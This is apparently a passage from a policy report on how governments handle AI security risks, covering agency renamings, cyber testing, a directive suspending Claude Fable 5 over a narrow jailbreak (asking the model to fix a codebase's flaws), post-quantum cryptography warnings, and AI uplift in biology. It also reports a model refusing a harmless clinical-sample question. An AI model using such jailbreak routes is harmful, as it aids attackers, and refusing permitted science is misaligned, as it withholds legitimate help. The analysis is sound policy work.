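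The US AI Safety Institute began under President Biden as part of NIST. Axios' *AI Safety Institute to be renamed Center for AI Safety and Leadership* (2025) reported in late May 2025 that the institute had narrowly escaped major cuts earlier in the year. The planned name kept the word "safety", but in June the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, chose Center for AI Standards and Innovation instead. He complained that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security", but promised in the same statement that AI systems would remain secure to "our national security standards". FedScoop's *Trump administration rebrands AI Safety Institute* found the centre's main duties largely unchanged, including its evaluations of models and its voluntary agreements with companies. Chris MacKenzie, in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, published by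 an advocacy group, credited bipartisan support with preserving the centre's core mission.

The American case supports only part of the explanation. The work survived, but the institute escaped the cuts before it was renamed, and its new name emphasized innovation. A bill that the House Science Committee (2026) published in June 2026 would add "security" to the name by establishing a Center for AI Security and Innovation. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2026* (2026) keeps "Standards and Innovation". Dropping "safety" seems to have mattered more than adopting "security".

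After Trump's September order the body became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’* describes the renaming as an attempt to improve the technology's public image, when 71% of respondents in one poll preferred stricter guardrails and 73% would oppose a new data centre in their community. The change had little to do with protecting safety work. The centre nearly lost its funding in early 2025 but has since become more important to the White House. CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* cites an October 2026 report that the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, and that a White House official blamed coordination problems with the Commerce Department. By then, two parts of the government wanted to direct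 the centre.

### Aschenbrenner's case for a state project

Some people also adopted the security framing because the argument for it convinced them. Leopold Aschenbrenner made that argument at length in *Situational Awareness* in June 2024, relying mainly on a forecast.

Aschenbrenner extrapolated the growth of computing power and the improvement of algorithms, and concluded that AI able to do the work of an AI researcher was plausible by 2027. Companies could then run very many copies of it, which would do years of research in much less time and produce AI far more capable than any human. A state with this technology could overwhelm one without it, perhaps even a nuclear power, so Aschenbrenner thought the free world's survival depended on developing it before China did. He believed AI companies guarded their secrets and weights so poorly that China could steal the lead. He also thought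 no start-up should be in charge of something so dangerous, and he expected the US government to take over with a secure national project comparable to the Manhattan Project.

Aschenbrenner's plan includes safety. He argues that a country with a comfortable lead could risk slowing down at the critical moment to make sure its systems were under control, whereas two countries running level could not. Of the four forms of containment, he puts denial first and relies on it to make system control possible. He puts self-restraint last, once the lead is secure.

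In 2025 the companies asked for fewer rules and a voluntary partnership, whereas Aschenbrenner wanted the state to take charge. His conclusion had official support by the end of 2024, when the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to develop artificial general intelligence. This does not prove that he influenced the commission, because its job is to study the security implications of the US relationship with China.

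The weakest step is using the lead to gain time. If Abiri is right that rivals catch up within months, a government might have to choose between slowing down for safety and staying ahead, and Sears's history of earlier threats suggests that great powers usually choose to stay ahead.

### Does race language lower military standards?

Khlaaf and Myers West (2025) argue in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* that talk of an arms race makes a country's own forces less safe. They work at the AI Now Institute, a research organisation critical of the AI industry. They say that AI companies and AI safety organisations have borrowed the vocabulary of safety engineering without its discipline, and that this helps unproven models get into military use.

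Safety engineers start from a limit on tolerable risk, which society should set for each use, and must then show that the system stays within it. Khlaaf and Myers West trace this approach to Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer who had worked on the Manhattan Project. Starr proposed that a person's risk of death from nuclear power should be no more than about one in 10,000 per year. Engineers now also grade safety functions by how often they fail when needed. The strictest grade allows at most one failure in 10,000 demands, and the loosest allows up to one in ten. A "safety case" is the argument, with evidence, that one system meets the limit for one purpose.

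AI developers use the term "safety" loosely. Khlaaf and Myers West object, for example, to claims that a model will not cause "large-scale catastrophe", because the claims don't specify a number or a use. A general test of a model's abilities cannot show that the model is safe for choosing targets, just as no single test could certify every kind of aircraft.

They also think this looser usage made safety easier to dismiss. Vance mocked "hand-wringing about safety" in the same speech in which he praised "reliable power plants", which are reliable partly because of safety engineering.

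Their military evidence consists of examples. Task Force Lima, a Pentagon group created to determine how to evaluate generative AI, tested general capabilities instead of building on established safety practice. Its work led to a new unit for "rapid user-centric experimentation". Israeli forces in Gaza used AI models to transcribe and translate intercepted communications, although the models had poor accuracy in Arabic. The forces also used mobile phone data to estimate how many civilians were in an area, without accounting for switched-off phones or children without phones.

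These examples suggest that armed forces have used AI without the proof that a reactor designer would have to supply. They do not show that race language was the cause. Khlaaf and Myers West do not measure standards before and after the language spread, or identify an American system that passed only because someone had lowered the standards. Israel was at war and had its own reasons to hurry. They also cite the Navy's chief information officer, who warned that commercial models were "not recommended for operational use cases", which suggests that some people in the military still defended the older standards. Khlaaf and Myers West treat the idea that models might act on their own as speculative, a position that the agent incidents of 2026 have made harder to maintain.

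Their point about secrecy applies to Aschenbrenner's project. Companies keep their methods confidential and armed forces classify how they use the results, so outsiders can check neither. A secured national project would protect the weights better, but it would also make it harder for outsiders to find out whether the system was safe.

### Which explanation fits which step?

| Date | Step | Explanation that fits best |
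|---|---|---|
| 2019 | US commission's report refers to China 696 times | Powers and budgets, since a national security commission wrote it |
| June 2024 | Aschenbrenner publishes *Situational Awareness* | None of the four; he argued from a forecast |
| Late 2024 | Commission on China recommends an AI "Manhattan Project" | Powers and budgets |
| February 2025 | Britain renames its AI Safety Institute | Refuge for safety work, in response to politics in Washington |
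| March 2025 | AI companies write to the US government about China | Company interest, though the government had already adopted the language |
| June 2025 | US institute becomes the Center for AI Standards and Innovation | Refuge for safety work, but through "innovation" more than "security" |
| 29 September 2026 | Trump orders agencies to say "Super Intelligence" | None of the four; the reported motive was public image |
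| 4 October 2026 | Trump announces the Super Intelligence Force | Demonstrated capability for its timing and tasks, but not for his stated reason |
| 13 October 2026 | McCallum announces MI5's AI Threat Assessment Centre | Demonstrated capability, together with MI5's existing role |
| 13 November 2026 | Pentagon renames its AI office and promises military superiority | Powers and budgets |

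## What do states do about AI that can break into computers?

An AI model can threaten computer systems by finding mistakes in software and using them to break in, or by finding weaknesses in the mathematics behind encryption. Governments and AI companies have responded by restricting who may use the most capable models (denial), repairing the systems that a model could attack (hardening), and testing models before release. Testing doesn't contain a dangerous capability by itself, but officials can use the results to judge how much denial and hardening they need.

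### Testing a whole attack

Britain's AI Security Institute tests frontier models on a simulated network attack with 32 steps. The length matters because real intrusions also take many steps. An attacker gets into one machine, finds a password there, uses it to reach a second machine, and continues until they control something valuable. A model that can find a single flaw may still fail partway through.

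Results on such a test can change suddenly because small improvements at each step compound. Suppose, for illustration, that a model succeeds at each step 95% of the time and cannot retry. It will complete all 32 steps in about 19% of its attempts, because 0.95 multiplied by itself 32 times is roughly 0.19. If its success rate per step rises to 99%, it will finish about 72% of the time. Officials who tracked only completed attacks would see models go from usually failing to usually succeeding within a short time. Counting the steps that a model completes would warn them earlier.

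A model that succeeds in a simulation might not get past staff who are watching for intruders, but OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents have already broken into real companies.

### Release to vetted users

A developer can restrict a dangerous model to users it has vetted. Anthropic did this with Claude Mythos Preview, and OpenAI did it with the strongest cyber functions of GPT-6 Astra. The companies, rather than a government, set both limits.

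Vetted release gives defenders time to find and fix flaws before attackers have an equally good tool. That time is limited because other developers may publish open-weight models that are just as capable. Vetted release also helps only approved users. A large bank is easy to check and has engineers who can use the model. Two volunteers who maintain free software used in the bank's systems may never apply for access, though a flaw in their code could expose the bank and thousands of other organisations.

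### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the general public, so it relied on safeguards against misuse rather than on a list of approved users. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the company worked with the US government, the AI Security Institute and private testers for thousands of hours in the weeks before launch, trying to defeat the safeguards. None of them found a universal jailbreak, meaning a method that broadly bypasses the safeguards and unlocks a wide range of cyber capabilities. Anthropic expected someone would eventually find one, so it also monitored how people used the model and kept customer data for 30 days.

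On 12 June 2026 the US government, citing national security authorities, issued an export control directive that suspended access to Fable 5 and a related model, Mythos 5, for every foreign national, including those living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic said it could comply only by disabling both models for all its customers. The directive therefore caused Americans to lose access too, although the government had not ordered that.

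The letter did not explain the concern. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a narrow jailbreak, which essentially meant asking Fable to read a particular codebase and fix any flaws. The company reviewed a demonstration, which it said turned up a few minor vulnerabilities that were already known. It added that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, were equally capable.

This account comes from Anthropic, which wanted its product back, and the government may have had stronger evidence that it did not share. Still, the request Anthropic describes is hard for any safeguard to judge, because someone who asks for a repair may only want to know where the flaw is. Blocking all such requests would also take the tool away from defenders.

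Testing before release did not prevent the dispute, because test results could not settle how much risk was acceptable. Anthropic was reassured by the absence of a universal jailbreak, while officials apparently thought a narrow one was enough to justify a recall. Anthropic argued that applying the same standard to every company would stop almost all new releases. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but wanted a transparent process, set out in statute and based on technical facts.

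In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig called the directive an escalation in the use of export controls. It advised AI companies to consider whether they needed a way to check their users' nationality. But nationality is a poor guide to misuse. Read literally, the directive would have let an American criminal keep using Fable while shutting out a British engineer repairing a hospital's software. The directive makes more sense as a measure against rival states, though officials may also have chosen export controls because they were the quickest legal power available.

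### How the encryption works

The US government's largest hardening effort in 2026 concerned encryption, which scrambles data so that only someone with the right key can read it. Two people who already share a secret key can use symmetric encryption, in which the same key scrambles and unscrambles the message. Valsorda explains in *Quantum Computers Are Not a Threat to 128-bit Symmetric Keys* that common symmetric methods should remain secure even against quantum computers, which use the physics of very small particles to solve certain problems much faster than ordinary computers can.

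A shopper and an online bank have to agree on a shared key over a line that others can tap. They do this with public-key cryptography, which uses calculations that are easy to perform and very hard to reverse. In RSA, one of the two main kinds, a computer multiplies two large prime numbers and publishes the product. Anyone who could work out the two primes from the product could break the encryption, but no known method lets an ordinary computer do this in a reasonable time when the numbers are large.

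The other main kind uses elliptic curves. A computer starts at a known point on a curve, performs a fixed operation a secret number of times, and publishes the final point. An attacker knows both points and has to find the secret number. On a 256-bit curve, such as the widely used P-256, the best publicly known method for an ordinary computer takes about 2<sup>128</sup> steps. A machine that performed a billion billion steps per second would need about 11 trillion years.

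Public-key cryptography does two jobs whenever someone opens a secure web page. *Casi todo Internet ya cifra para la era cuántica*, a Spanish account from Xataka, compares them to a lock and a seal. The lock is the key that the two computers agree on to hide their conversation. The seal is a digital signature, which proves that a bank's website really belongs to the bank or that a software update really comes from the manufacturer. An attacker who can break the lock can read the conversation, and one who can forge the seal can impersonate the bank.

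A large enough quantum computer could break both RSA and elliptic curves, but nobody has built one. In *A Cryptography Engineer's Perspective on Quantum Computing Timelines*, Valsorda writes that a Google paper sharply reduced the estimated resources needed to break 256-bit curves, and that this made him see the switch to quantum-resistant methods as more urgent.

Post-quantum cryptography replaces the vulnerable calculations with ones that should resist both ordinary and quantum computers. The two main US standards are ML-KEM, for agreeing on keys, and ML-DSA, for making signatures. Both rely on lattices, which are regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions. Certain searches in a lattice, such as finding the point nearest to a given position, seem to be very hard for any computer. These methods run on ordinary computers, so organisations can adopt them now. They would also help if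 an AI model found a way to break the older methods without a quantum computer.

### The warning of 2 December 2026

The United States had begun the change before the December warning. In June 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14412, "Securing the Nation Against Advanced Cryptographic Attacks". Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*, report that the order gave federal agencies until 2035 to finish. The most important systems had earlier deadlines, 2030 for agreeing on encryption keys and 2031 for digital signatures.

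On 30 November Anthropic published four papers on lattices, with results found by its unreleased Claude models. ETV Bharat's *US Tech Giants Back Government Push For Quantum-Safe Security* (2026) reproduces the company's summary. The main result was a method by which a quantum computer could, in theory, solve some of the problems behind the ML-KEM and ML-DSA standards "asymptotically faster" than before. This means the method is faster only for keys far larger than those in real use, and for real keys it is much slower than existing methods. Anthropic still considered both standards among the strongest available, but said the result lowered its long-term confidence in structured lattices, which both use. The other three papers raised its confidence in unstructured lattices. Anthropic had shown drafts to outside cryptographers and the US government before publishing.

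Two days later the government issued a warning about something else:

- The National Security Agency (NSA), which both protects American government communications and intercepts foreign ones, told the operators of national security systems to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography immediately. It said that AI companies had disclosed discoveries that affected some cryptography in current use, and called this a "significant threat".
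- In a joint statement, the NSA, the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) told the public that the advances did "not present an immediate and widespread threat". They had reached this judgment in consultation with the companies.
- Late that evening Amazon, Anthropic, Apple, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Oracle endorsed the guidance and urged organisations to move as soon as possible.

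The agencies did not identify the affected methods, describe the discoveries or name the companies that made them. A US official told the Wall Street Journal that the warning concerned a different discovery from the one Anthropic had published, according to Hindustan Times' *NSA Urges Immediate Cryptographic Upgrade, Citing AI and Quantum Advances*. British officials also confirmed that an undisclosed discovery existed and said it posed no immediate threat, according to a Register report quoted in Tsai's *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (2026).

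The NSA's "significant threat" and the joint statement's "no immediate and widespread threat" can both be true because they were meant for different audiences. The NSA was addressing people who run military and intelligence networks, where equipment may stay in use for decades and secrets may matter for as long. An adversary can record their encrypted traffic today and wait for a way to read it, which is called "harvest now, decrypt later". The joint statement was for a wider audience, most of whom need only install updates. Arab News reports that a spokesperson for the British prime minister took the same position as the joint statement, saying "this isn't an attack" and that nobody had compromised any data.

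NIST, which sets the civilian standards, published a short statement on 3 December. Soghoian (2026) notes in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* that NIST expressed confidence in the post-quantum standards after assessing Anthropic's research but apparently did not address the private disclosures. NIST also said it would soon publish a faster timetable for retiring the older methods, so the June deadlines may not last.

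### What experts dispute

Experts disagree about which methods the discovery affects and how badly. The most detailed public guess came from Filippo Valsorda, a cryptography engineer who maintains encryption software for the Go programming language. Within hours of the warning, he concluded in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory* (2026) that 256-bit elliptic curves were "likely broken or significantly weaker than we thought". He had no inside information and reasoned from what the NSA had written.

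Valsorda thought the attack probably worked on ordinary computers, because AI companies had discovered it and no agency mentioned progress in building quantum ones. He also looked at the list of methods that the NSA wanted operators to find in their systems. It covered every elliptic curve except two larger ones, P-384 and P-521, and it named EdDSA, a signature method that usually relies on a curve of about 256 bits. The list did not include RSA. For systems that could not yet move to post-quantum signatures, the NSA accepted RSA or P-384 as a stopgap. It also accepted hybrids, which combine an old method with a new one so that an attacker has to break both. The NSA had previously recommended against hybrids, and Valsorda took the change as a sign of hurry.

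Ryan Hurst, who also writes about security, was less convinced. In *Why the NSA wants you to hurry*, Hurst (2026) points out that the NSA's earlier guidance already specified P-384 and RSA with keys of at least 3,072 bits, so he would have expected them in the advisory with or without a new attack. Xataka adds that the NSA had left P-256 out of its recommendations as early as 2015, and that no confirmed attack followed. Hurst's objection greatly weakens the evidence from the list, but it doesn't explain why the NSA now named EdDSA or accepted hybrids.

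Other claims are harder to check. Matthew Prince, Cloudflare's chief executive, said that his company had been part of a briefing and that the matter was "a big deal". He advised people to assume that the problem affected both RSA and elliptic curves. He may have been saying what he knew, or giving cautious advice that avoided revealing it. The security expert Bruce Schneier initially wrote in *NSA Urging Rapid Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography* that the warning had surprised him and that the new algorithms are all relatively young. According to Soghoian, Schneier later added that a reliable source had told him P-256 was broken, with the caution that cryptographers use "broken" differently from most people.

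Cryptographers may call a method broken once someone finds an attack noticeably faster than the best one known, even if the attack is still too slow to use. Suppose a new attack on P-256 needed 2<sup>100</sup> steps instead of 2<sup>128</sup>. It would be over 200 million times faster, but a machine that performs a billion billion steps per second would still need about 40,000 years. If further work cut the attack to 2<sup>80</sup> steps, the same machine would finish in two weeks. In this invented example, experts could sincerely call the method broken after the first attack while officials sincerely denied an immediate threat. Officials still might not want to wait for the next improvement, particularly when AI models are doing some of the research.

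Rob Joyce, a former NSA official, thought people were reading too much into the agency's warning about encryption, which he called a strategic priority and not a tactical emergency. Experts told Geller (2026), in *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion*, that they saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption, but they still advised businesses to move quickly. Edoardo Persichetti, a mathematician at Florida Atlantic University, told Newsweek that such a warning from the NSA was "quite rare" (Paoletto, *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat*).

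The public evidence makes a weakness in 256-bit curves plausible but does not confirm it. Hurst and Valsorda read the advisory differently, but both want a faster move to post-quantum cryptography.

### Why replacing encryption is difficult

The timetable in the executive order assumes that attackers will need a quantum computer. Organisations started with encryption because an adversary could record messages now and decrypt them later. Signatures seemed less urgent because a forger needs a working quantum computer at the time of the attack, and nobody has one yet that can do this. If an ordinary computer can forge signatures, systems could be attacked during the extra year that the order allows for replacing them.

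Signatures have also changed the least. Xataka cites a test of 40 well-known websites, of which 37 used post-quantum encryption to agree on keys. None used post-quantum signatures, and 16 signed with P-256. Besides adding new signatures, engineers have to remove the old signing keys from every device that trusts them, such as a router, payment terminal or car, because the device will otherwise accept forgeries made with those keys. Some of these devices are hard to update.

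The NSA advised isolating and monitoring systems that operators cannot fix immediately, according to CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses*. Few hospitals or power companies can disconnect much of their equipment and keep working. Rushed replacement is also dangerous. Soghoian fears something like the preparations for the year 2000 without the years of planning and testing, and thinks haste could take important systems offline. Valsorda, though alarmed, concedes that software flaws that let attackers run code remotely may still matter more than weak cryptography. An organisation that moved all its engineers from repairing software to replacing encryption could become easier to break into.

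The new methods might have weaknesses too. ML-KEM and ML-DSA use structured lattices, and Anthropic had just lost some long-term confidence in those, so it recommended hybrids and systems whose owners can switch methods quickly if someone finds a flaw.

Secrecy makes all of this harder to plan. If the agencies had named the weak method, engineers could have replaced it first and left the rest for later, but attackers would also have known where to look. The agencies withheld the name to give defenders time to upgrade. The benefit may be small, since Valsorda published a plausible target the same day, and a rival with a capable enough model could make the discovery itself. The agencies seem to expect something like this, because their joint statement called widespread use of AI "inevitable", including by criminals and adversaries, and gave this as a reason to upgrade.

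### Agencies that defend and attack

The NSA's two jobs give it a conflict of interest in this work, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre has a similar conflict because it is part of GCHQ. As in the Halyard example, once the defenders repair a flaw, their colleagues can no longer exploit it.

Soghoian asks whether the NSA already knew about the weaknesses that the AI companies found. The NSA claims to employ more mathematicians than anyone else in the United States. The documents that Edward Snowden leaked in 2013 showed that it had put secret weaknesses into hardware and standards, but they revealed very little about its success at breaking codes. Only people with access to classified information can say whether it knew, and Soghoian does not claim to know. He argues that if the agency knew and had spoken up, the country could have started its migration earlier and avoided a rushed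 and expensive one.

The suspicion has a precedent, but the conclusion does not. In April 2014, researchers revealed Heartbleed, a flaw in the popular encryption software OpenSSL that let attackers read passwords and keys from a server's memory. Bloomberg reported, citing two anonymous sources, that the NSA had known about the flaw for at least two years and used it. The NSA denied this.

US officials use the Vulnerabilities Equities Process to decide whether to disclose a flaw the government has found or keep it for intelligence work. Soghoian thinks the process is tilted towards secrecy and probably does not cover attacks on the mathematics of cryptography. He wants people from outside the intelligence agencies to take part in these decisions. Such secrets can also leak, as the NSA hacking tool EternalBlue did in 2017.

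AI companies have changed this choice. When only the NSA knows of a weakness, it can keep the secret until someone else finds it. In December 2026 the companies already knew, and at least one other company, Cloudflare, had received a briefing. The NSA could expect further discoveries, so silence would have made little sense even for an agency that cared only about espionage. Its advice to replace the older methods is good evidence that its defenders had a say. It is weaker evidence of self-restraint, because the agency may have given up an advantage it was about to lose anyway.

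The NSA may not have given up the advantage entirely. It has advised Americans to switch to new encryption, but it could still exploit foreign networks that are slow to do so. The NSA warned that adversaries were collecting encrypted data to read later, but CBS News points out that American intelligence agencies collect it too. New encryption cannot protect messages that an agency has already recorded, so if the discovery leads to a practical attack, the NSA could use it on years of other people's messages.

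## What do states do about AI that could help make biological weapons?

An AI model can attack a computer network directly, but making a pathogen takes laboratory work. Most of the concern is therefore about uplift, which is how much more an AI system improves a person's chance of completing a harmful task than other available help would. People can already learn a great deal of biology from textbooks, videos and published papers, so a model that explains a procedure perfectly provides little uplift if a search engine would have helped the same person just as much.

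Nobody has measured this uplift precisely. Governments have acted anyway, mainly by trying to control who can obtain synthetic DNA.

### A trial with 153 novices

By early 2025, AI models were doing very well on written biology tests. METR (2026), an American organisation that evaluates AI systems, reports that OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94% of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. It was unclear whether models that scored this well could help a beginner do more in a laboratory.

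Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested whether AI models help novices do laboratory biology. They ran a randomised trial in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in the summer of 2025 with 153 people who had very little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. They randomly assigned 77 to use AI models as well as the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. For eight weeks the participants worked without human guidance in a fully equipped laboratory. They received goals but no instructions, and had to work out which materials they needed. The AI group could use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the safety classifiers that normally block dangerous requests.

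The tasks imitated building a virus from a known genetic sequence. The main measure was whether a participant completed all three core tasks, which were growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing a harmless virus that researchers use in gene therapy. The staff who judged the samples did not know which group had produced them.

In the AI group, 4 of 77 people (5.2%) completed the core tasks, compared with 5 of 76 (6.6%) in the internet group. The AI group was 0.79 times as likely to succeed, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.24 to 2.62. The result is therefore compatible with AI cutting a novice's chances to about a quarter or more than doubling them. Active Site, which ran the trial, explains in *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* that with so few successes "one or two lucky participants can swing the result". Two more successes would have put the AI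 group ahead, at 7.8%.

On the smaller step of growing cells, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the others, a difference just short of statistical significance. AI users also had higher completion rates at 21 of the 22 monitored steps. Hong and colleagues then pooled the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI made success at a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it carries less weight than the result they had planned to report.

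The trial has other limits:

- The researchers had expected 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group to succeed. With the much lower rates they found, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.
- Participants did not have to set up a laboratory, obtain the materials or join the tasks into one continuous project. A real attacker would have to do all three.
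- Many people used the models poorly. Forty per cent of the AI group never uploaded an image for a model to examine, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model.
- The models date from mid-2025, and Hong and colleagues warn against treating the result as a worst case for newer ones.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body set up by large AI companies, helped fund the trial. It was consulted on aspects of the design but had no authority over it.

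### Was it the hands or the advice?

Some readers of the trial concluded that biology depends on tacit knowledge, practical skill that people acquire only by doing the work. If they are right, better models will not help novices much. Others thought the models had not been good enough.

In November 2026, researchers from RAND and the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio published evidence for the second view. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) examined participants' laboratory notebooks and their conversations with the models. It focused on a step that needs no manual skill, choosing the right pieces of DNA from a list before assembling them.

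According to the original data, 56 people in the AI group had asked for the right pieces, but many of them had also asked for wrong ones and then used those. Only 29 had used both the right pieces and a method that could work, and 12 of them assembled the pieces correctly. That is a success rate of 41%, compared with 21% if all 56 are counted, so the handiwork may have been less of an obstacle than it first seemed. The models had often given wrong advice, and Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of the same mistakes and cope better with badly worded questions.

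This weakens the case that tacit knowledge will keep novices out, but it does not show that 2026 models provide large uplift. People who chose the wrong pieces might still have failed in the lab with the right ones, and a correct answer to an old question does not show that the experiment would succeed. The 41% is the success rate among AI users and does not measure how much better they did than people without AI. At most, the two studies support the conclusion that mid-2025 models helped novices modestly, if at all, and that one reason the help was so limited is disappearing.

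### What developers say about their own models

AI companies have to decide how to release their models before such evidence arrives. The largest ones have written safety policies that set capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which a model needs stronger safeguards. In biology, a threshold typically describes a model that could significantly help someone with basic technical training make a biological weapon. The company itself decides whether a model has reached the threshold.

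In September 2026 Anthropic's safeguards interrupted some biology users of Claude Opus 5.5 with a notice that the model "is more capable and has stronger safeguards as a result". This was Anthropic's own judgement, and the notice did not include a measure of how much the model would help an attacker. In June the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had signed an open letter (quoted in The Decoder's *AI can now coach amateur virologists*) saying there was "a real possibility" that the knowledge barriers to biological weapons would meaningfully erode. The letter was a forecast and did not claim that any particular model had crossed a threshold.

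Stronger safeguards can hinder legitimate science. In *Asking open models about molecular biology* (2026), a blog post on bede.im, a researcher put a question about preparing clinical samples to several models. Claude Opus 5.5 refused on biosecurity grounds. Four leading open-weight models answered, and an expert colleague gave the best of their answers 85%, compared with 75% for the older Claude Opus 5. A user refused by one company's model may therefore turn to another model. The test used one harmless question and one grader, so it does not show that open-weight models would help someone make a weapon.

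### Why governments concentrate on DNA

A design for a pathogen does no harm until someone makes the pathogen, which usually requires synthetic DNA. A laboratory can order the DNA from a specialised company or print it in-house on a benchtop synthesiser, and either the company or the machine could block a dangerous design. ChinaTalk's *How the US and China Can Cooperate on AI Biorisk* calls DNA suppliers one of the few chokepoints between biological know-how and actual capability.

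A company screens an order by comparing the sequence with databases of known pathogens and toxins and checking who the customer is. It then fills the order, delays it to ask questions, or refuses it. Refusals by an AI model are a form of denial, while screening is closer to hardening because it still works once a capable model is freely available. Screening also doesn't interfere with most biological research, since few researchers need the sequences in those databases.

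Companies that sell synthetic DNA began screening orders voluntarily. Leading suppliers formed the International Gene Synthesis Consortium in 2009 and agreed on a common screening procedure, according to The Scientist's *Biotechs Bolster Biosecurity to Safeguard the Future of Nucleic Acid Sequencing*. Jason Gammack, whose company sells synthetic DNA, considers this useful but "largely an honor system". He points out in *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System* that screening costs money, delays orders and sometimes means turning away a paying customer, so suppliers that skip it can win business from those that don't.

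In April 2024 the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) issued its *Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, which followed from President Biden's executive order on AI and described screening as a way to manage AI's risks. The framework told scientists with federal life sciences funding to buy synthetic nucleic acids only from suppliers that screened. In May 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to revise or replace it, according to ASPR's *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, a health department page. The replacement took another eighteen months.

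### The US policy of 5 November 2026

The new policy is called NSTM-6, the National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening. Nucleic acids are DNA and its chemical relative RNA, and nucleotides are the units that make up both. Two biosecurity specialists at the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American non-profit, summarise the policy in NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*

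- **Who must comply.** Anyone who receives federal life sciences funding, directly or through another recipient, must buy synthetic DNA, RNA and benchtop machines from certified "Adherent Suppliers".
- **Which orders.** To qualify, a supplier must screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides.
- **Verified screening.** The supplier must use a screening system that NIST has verified. NIST will write the standards, maintain the list of sequences of concern, and test suppliers and screeners by trying to get dangerous orders past them. Before this, suppliers mostly vouched for themselves.
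- **Customer checks.** Suppliers must verify their customers and keep records for at least eight years. Screeners will report flagged orders directly to federal authorities such as the FBI, and suppliers will report any concern they can't resolve.
- **Benchtop machines.** A new machine must refuse any job that a verified screener has not authorised. It may work offline only to a limited extent, under conditions that NIST has verified.
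- **Penalties.** An institution that breaks the rules can lose its funding immediately and become ineligible for federal money for up to five years. One researcher's violation can count against the whole institution. The government can also use the False Claims Act, a law against defrauding it.

The government will phase in the policy over 340 days and apply it in full from October 2027.

Biosecurity experts welcomed the new US rules on synthetic DNA with reservations. Drew Endy of Stanford called the change from voluntary to verified screening real progress, according to *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese account of a report in *Science*. Endy was less sure that NIST would get enough money, because it has much to do in a short time and the policy doesn't provide an adequate budget. Kevin Esvelt of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology worried about the 50-nucleotide threshold, because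 suppliers don't have to check shorter pieces and a customer can spread purchases over several companies. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University noted that the rules for benchtop machines apply only to new ones. The government encourages manufacturers to buy back or exchange the many machines already in use, but does not require it.

Technical change may make the threshold a bigger problem. In *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, Monrad, Janika and Tessa (2026) welcomed the policy on behalf of Sentinel Bio, a non-profit that also helped to fund the novice trial. But they concluded that screening gene-length orders was no longer enough on its own, because methods of assembling DNA had improved. They want screening of ever shorter pieces and better security for benchtop machines, and they know of nobody working full-time on the security of those machines.

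### Two orders for the same gene

Suppose that in November 2027 a university laboratory with a federal grant orders a 900-nucleotide gene of a dangerous virus for vaccine research. The laboratory has to use a certified supplier, or the whole university could lose federal funding. The supplier's screener recognises the sequence and reports the order to the FBI. The supplier then contacts the university, confirms that the laboratory exists and has a good reason for the work, and sends the DNA. It keeps a record of the order until at least 2035.

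Suppose someone with private money orders the same gene for a rented laboratory, from a supplier that has only private customers. NSTM-6 does not apply to the buyer, and the supplier has no reason to seek certification. The supplier may screen the order voluntarily, as members of the industry consortium do, but the policy does not require it to examine the sequence, identify the buyer or keep a record. The policy therefore subjects the university to closer inspection than the private buyer, although the university already has a biosafety officer, a public address and a reputation to lose.

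The gap exists because the policy relies on conditions attached to federal grants, which a president can set without a new law but which don't bind people who take no federal money. According to NTI, agencies are supposed to implement the policy in a way that encourages screening of all orders, but the text doesn't explain how. Suppliers whose customers include people with and without federal funding may find it simpler to screen everyone, which would narrow the gap. A later president could revise the policy or drop it, as Trump did with Biden's.

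### Bills that would cover private buyers

Congress could close the gap by putting the duty on suppliers instead of buyers. Senator Tom Cotton, a Republican, introduced the Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act (S. 3741) on 29 January 2026, and Senator Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, supports it. According to Mondaq's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework*, the bill would direct the commerce secretary to require gene synthesis companies to screen both orders and customers. It would also set up a place at NIST to test biosecurity tools and require the government to look for gaps in its existing powers.

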